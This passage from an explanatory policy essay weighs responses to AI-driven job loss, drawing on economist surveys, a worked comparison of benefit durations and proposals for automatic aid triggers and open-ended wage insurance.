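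Taxing or slowing automation also raises practical problems. A tax would have to separate software that replaces workers from software that helps them, and the same AI model can do both. If only one country slows down, its companies may lose business to foreign competitors, and their workers may lose their jobs anyway. Third Way wants the United States to win the AI race so that authoritarian countries don't set the rules, and Raimondo argues that slowing development would not work. A milder step would be to remove existing incentives to automate. Beraja and Zorzi cite research showing that the US tax system favors automation, so treating workers and machines more equally would slow adoption somewhat without a new tax.

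### What economists and the public prefer

The Forecasting Research Institute asked survey participants which policies they supported. Among economists, 71.8 percent favored retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4 percent favored a universal basic income and 13.7 percent favored a job guarantee, under which the government offers work to anyone who wants it. The public supported both retraining and the two broader policies.

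Retraining suits a disruption in which displaced workers soon find lasting jobs in other occupations, while a job guarantee or basic income would help even if they didn't. The economists' preference for retraining could therefore reflect a belief in a quick return to equilibrium, but it could equally reflect doubts about the cost of the broader policies or their effect on people's willingness to work. They also expected AI to reduce labor force participation for decades if it progressed rapidly, so many of them can't have favored retraining in the belief that everyone would soon be back at work.

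Economists' preference for targeted policies fits the view that AI's effects will be uneven. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* also recommends targeted policies that governments can adapt, rather than sweeping intervention. But it's odd that retraining is so popular among economists when the evidence for wage insurance looks stronger.

### Planning for too short or too long a transition

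People may need long-lasting benefits, but these lead some recipients to look for work less urgently. Solon and Gramm warn in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that larger safety nets could idle millions of workers. If they are right, a government that extends benefits because it expects a long disruption could help make the disruption longer.

The table compares six months of benefits with 18 for the same worker, who earned $5,000 a month, assuming that each extra month of available benefits lengthens the average job search by a tenth of a month. With six months of benefits, the search takes three months in a short transition and 18 months in a long one.

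| Transition | Benefits available | Time out of work | Benefits paid | Time without pay or benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 months | 3 months | $7,500 | None |
| Short | 18 months | 4.2 months | $10,500 | None |
| Long | 6 months | 18 months | $15,000 | 12 months |
| Long | 18 months | 19.2 months | $45,000 | 1.2 months |

Planning for too long a transition means higher taxes and the loss of 1.2 months of work, worth $6,000. If the transition outlasts the plan, the worker goes a year without income and may run up debts, lose a home or stop looking for work altogether. Later aid may not undo the damage.

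A government can weigh these errors without knowing how long the transition will last. If each month without income does $2,000 of harm beyond the missing money, the longer benefits prevent $21,600 of harm in a long transition. They cost $6,000 in lost work whether the transition is short or long. On these assumptions, the longer benefits are worth having if the chance of a long transition is above about 28 percent. That threshold would rise to about 63 percent if the benefits slowed job search twice as much. It would fall if jobs were so scarce that someone else filled any vacancy the worker was slow to take.

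The same reasoning doesn't justify every precaution. A government that offers long unemployment benefits pays for them mostly when people stay unemployed, but slowing adoption would delay the gains from AI even if displaced workers found jobs quickly. Similarly, a permanent basic income would cost just as much if the transition were short.

### Aid that extends automatically

A government can avoid much of this choice by offering six months of benefits in normal times and extending them when employment data worsen. In the example, people in a short transition would then have no reason to search more slowly, and people in a long one would still be covered. Third Way proposes automatic triggers of this kind when layoffs spike. Anthropic's policy framework groups its proposals into tiers for increasing levels of disruption, and policymakers would judge when to move to the next tier. The highest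 tier addresses the possibility that most people can no longer earn a living from work.

Automatic rules take effect quickly. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession, when a legislature may still be debating a response. The Economic Security Project draws on the failures of past trade assistance to stress that aid should also arrive fast and match the scale of the disruption.

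Choosing the data for a trigger is harder. A trigger based on layoffs would have missed the bank that cut its junior staff by 40 percent without dismissing anyone. The unemployment rate can also mislead, because it can fall when people stop looking for work. A rule based on the age-adjusted employment-to-population ratio would catch both problems, but it would also respond to people who had chosen to work less.

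Some triggers also assume that a disruption will be short. Suppose benefits are extended only while unemployment is above 6.5 percent and at least 10 percent higher than in one of the previous two years. If unemployment rises from 5 percent to 7.5 percent in the first year and then stays at 8, the extension begins that year and ends in the third, when unemployment is still 8 percent but no longer rising. The US extended benefits program has long used such comparisons with earlier years. They make sense in a recession, but in a slow transition they would end the aid just as people began to need it most. A rule based only on the level of unemployment would avoid this.

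Governments can also tie aid to each worker's own earnings instead of to national data. Wage insurance without a time limit would pay for two years if a worker's pay recovered in two years, and until retirement if it never recovered, so nobody would have to predict the half-life. But if the insurance covered half of lost pay, a worker who got a $1,000 raise would lose $500 in payments and have less reason to look for better-paid work. The government also could not estimate the cost in advance, and the cost would be highest in the long disruption the insurance was meant for.
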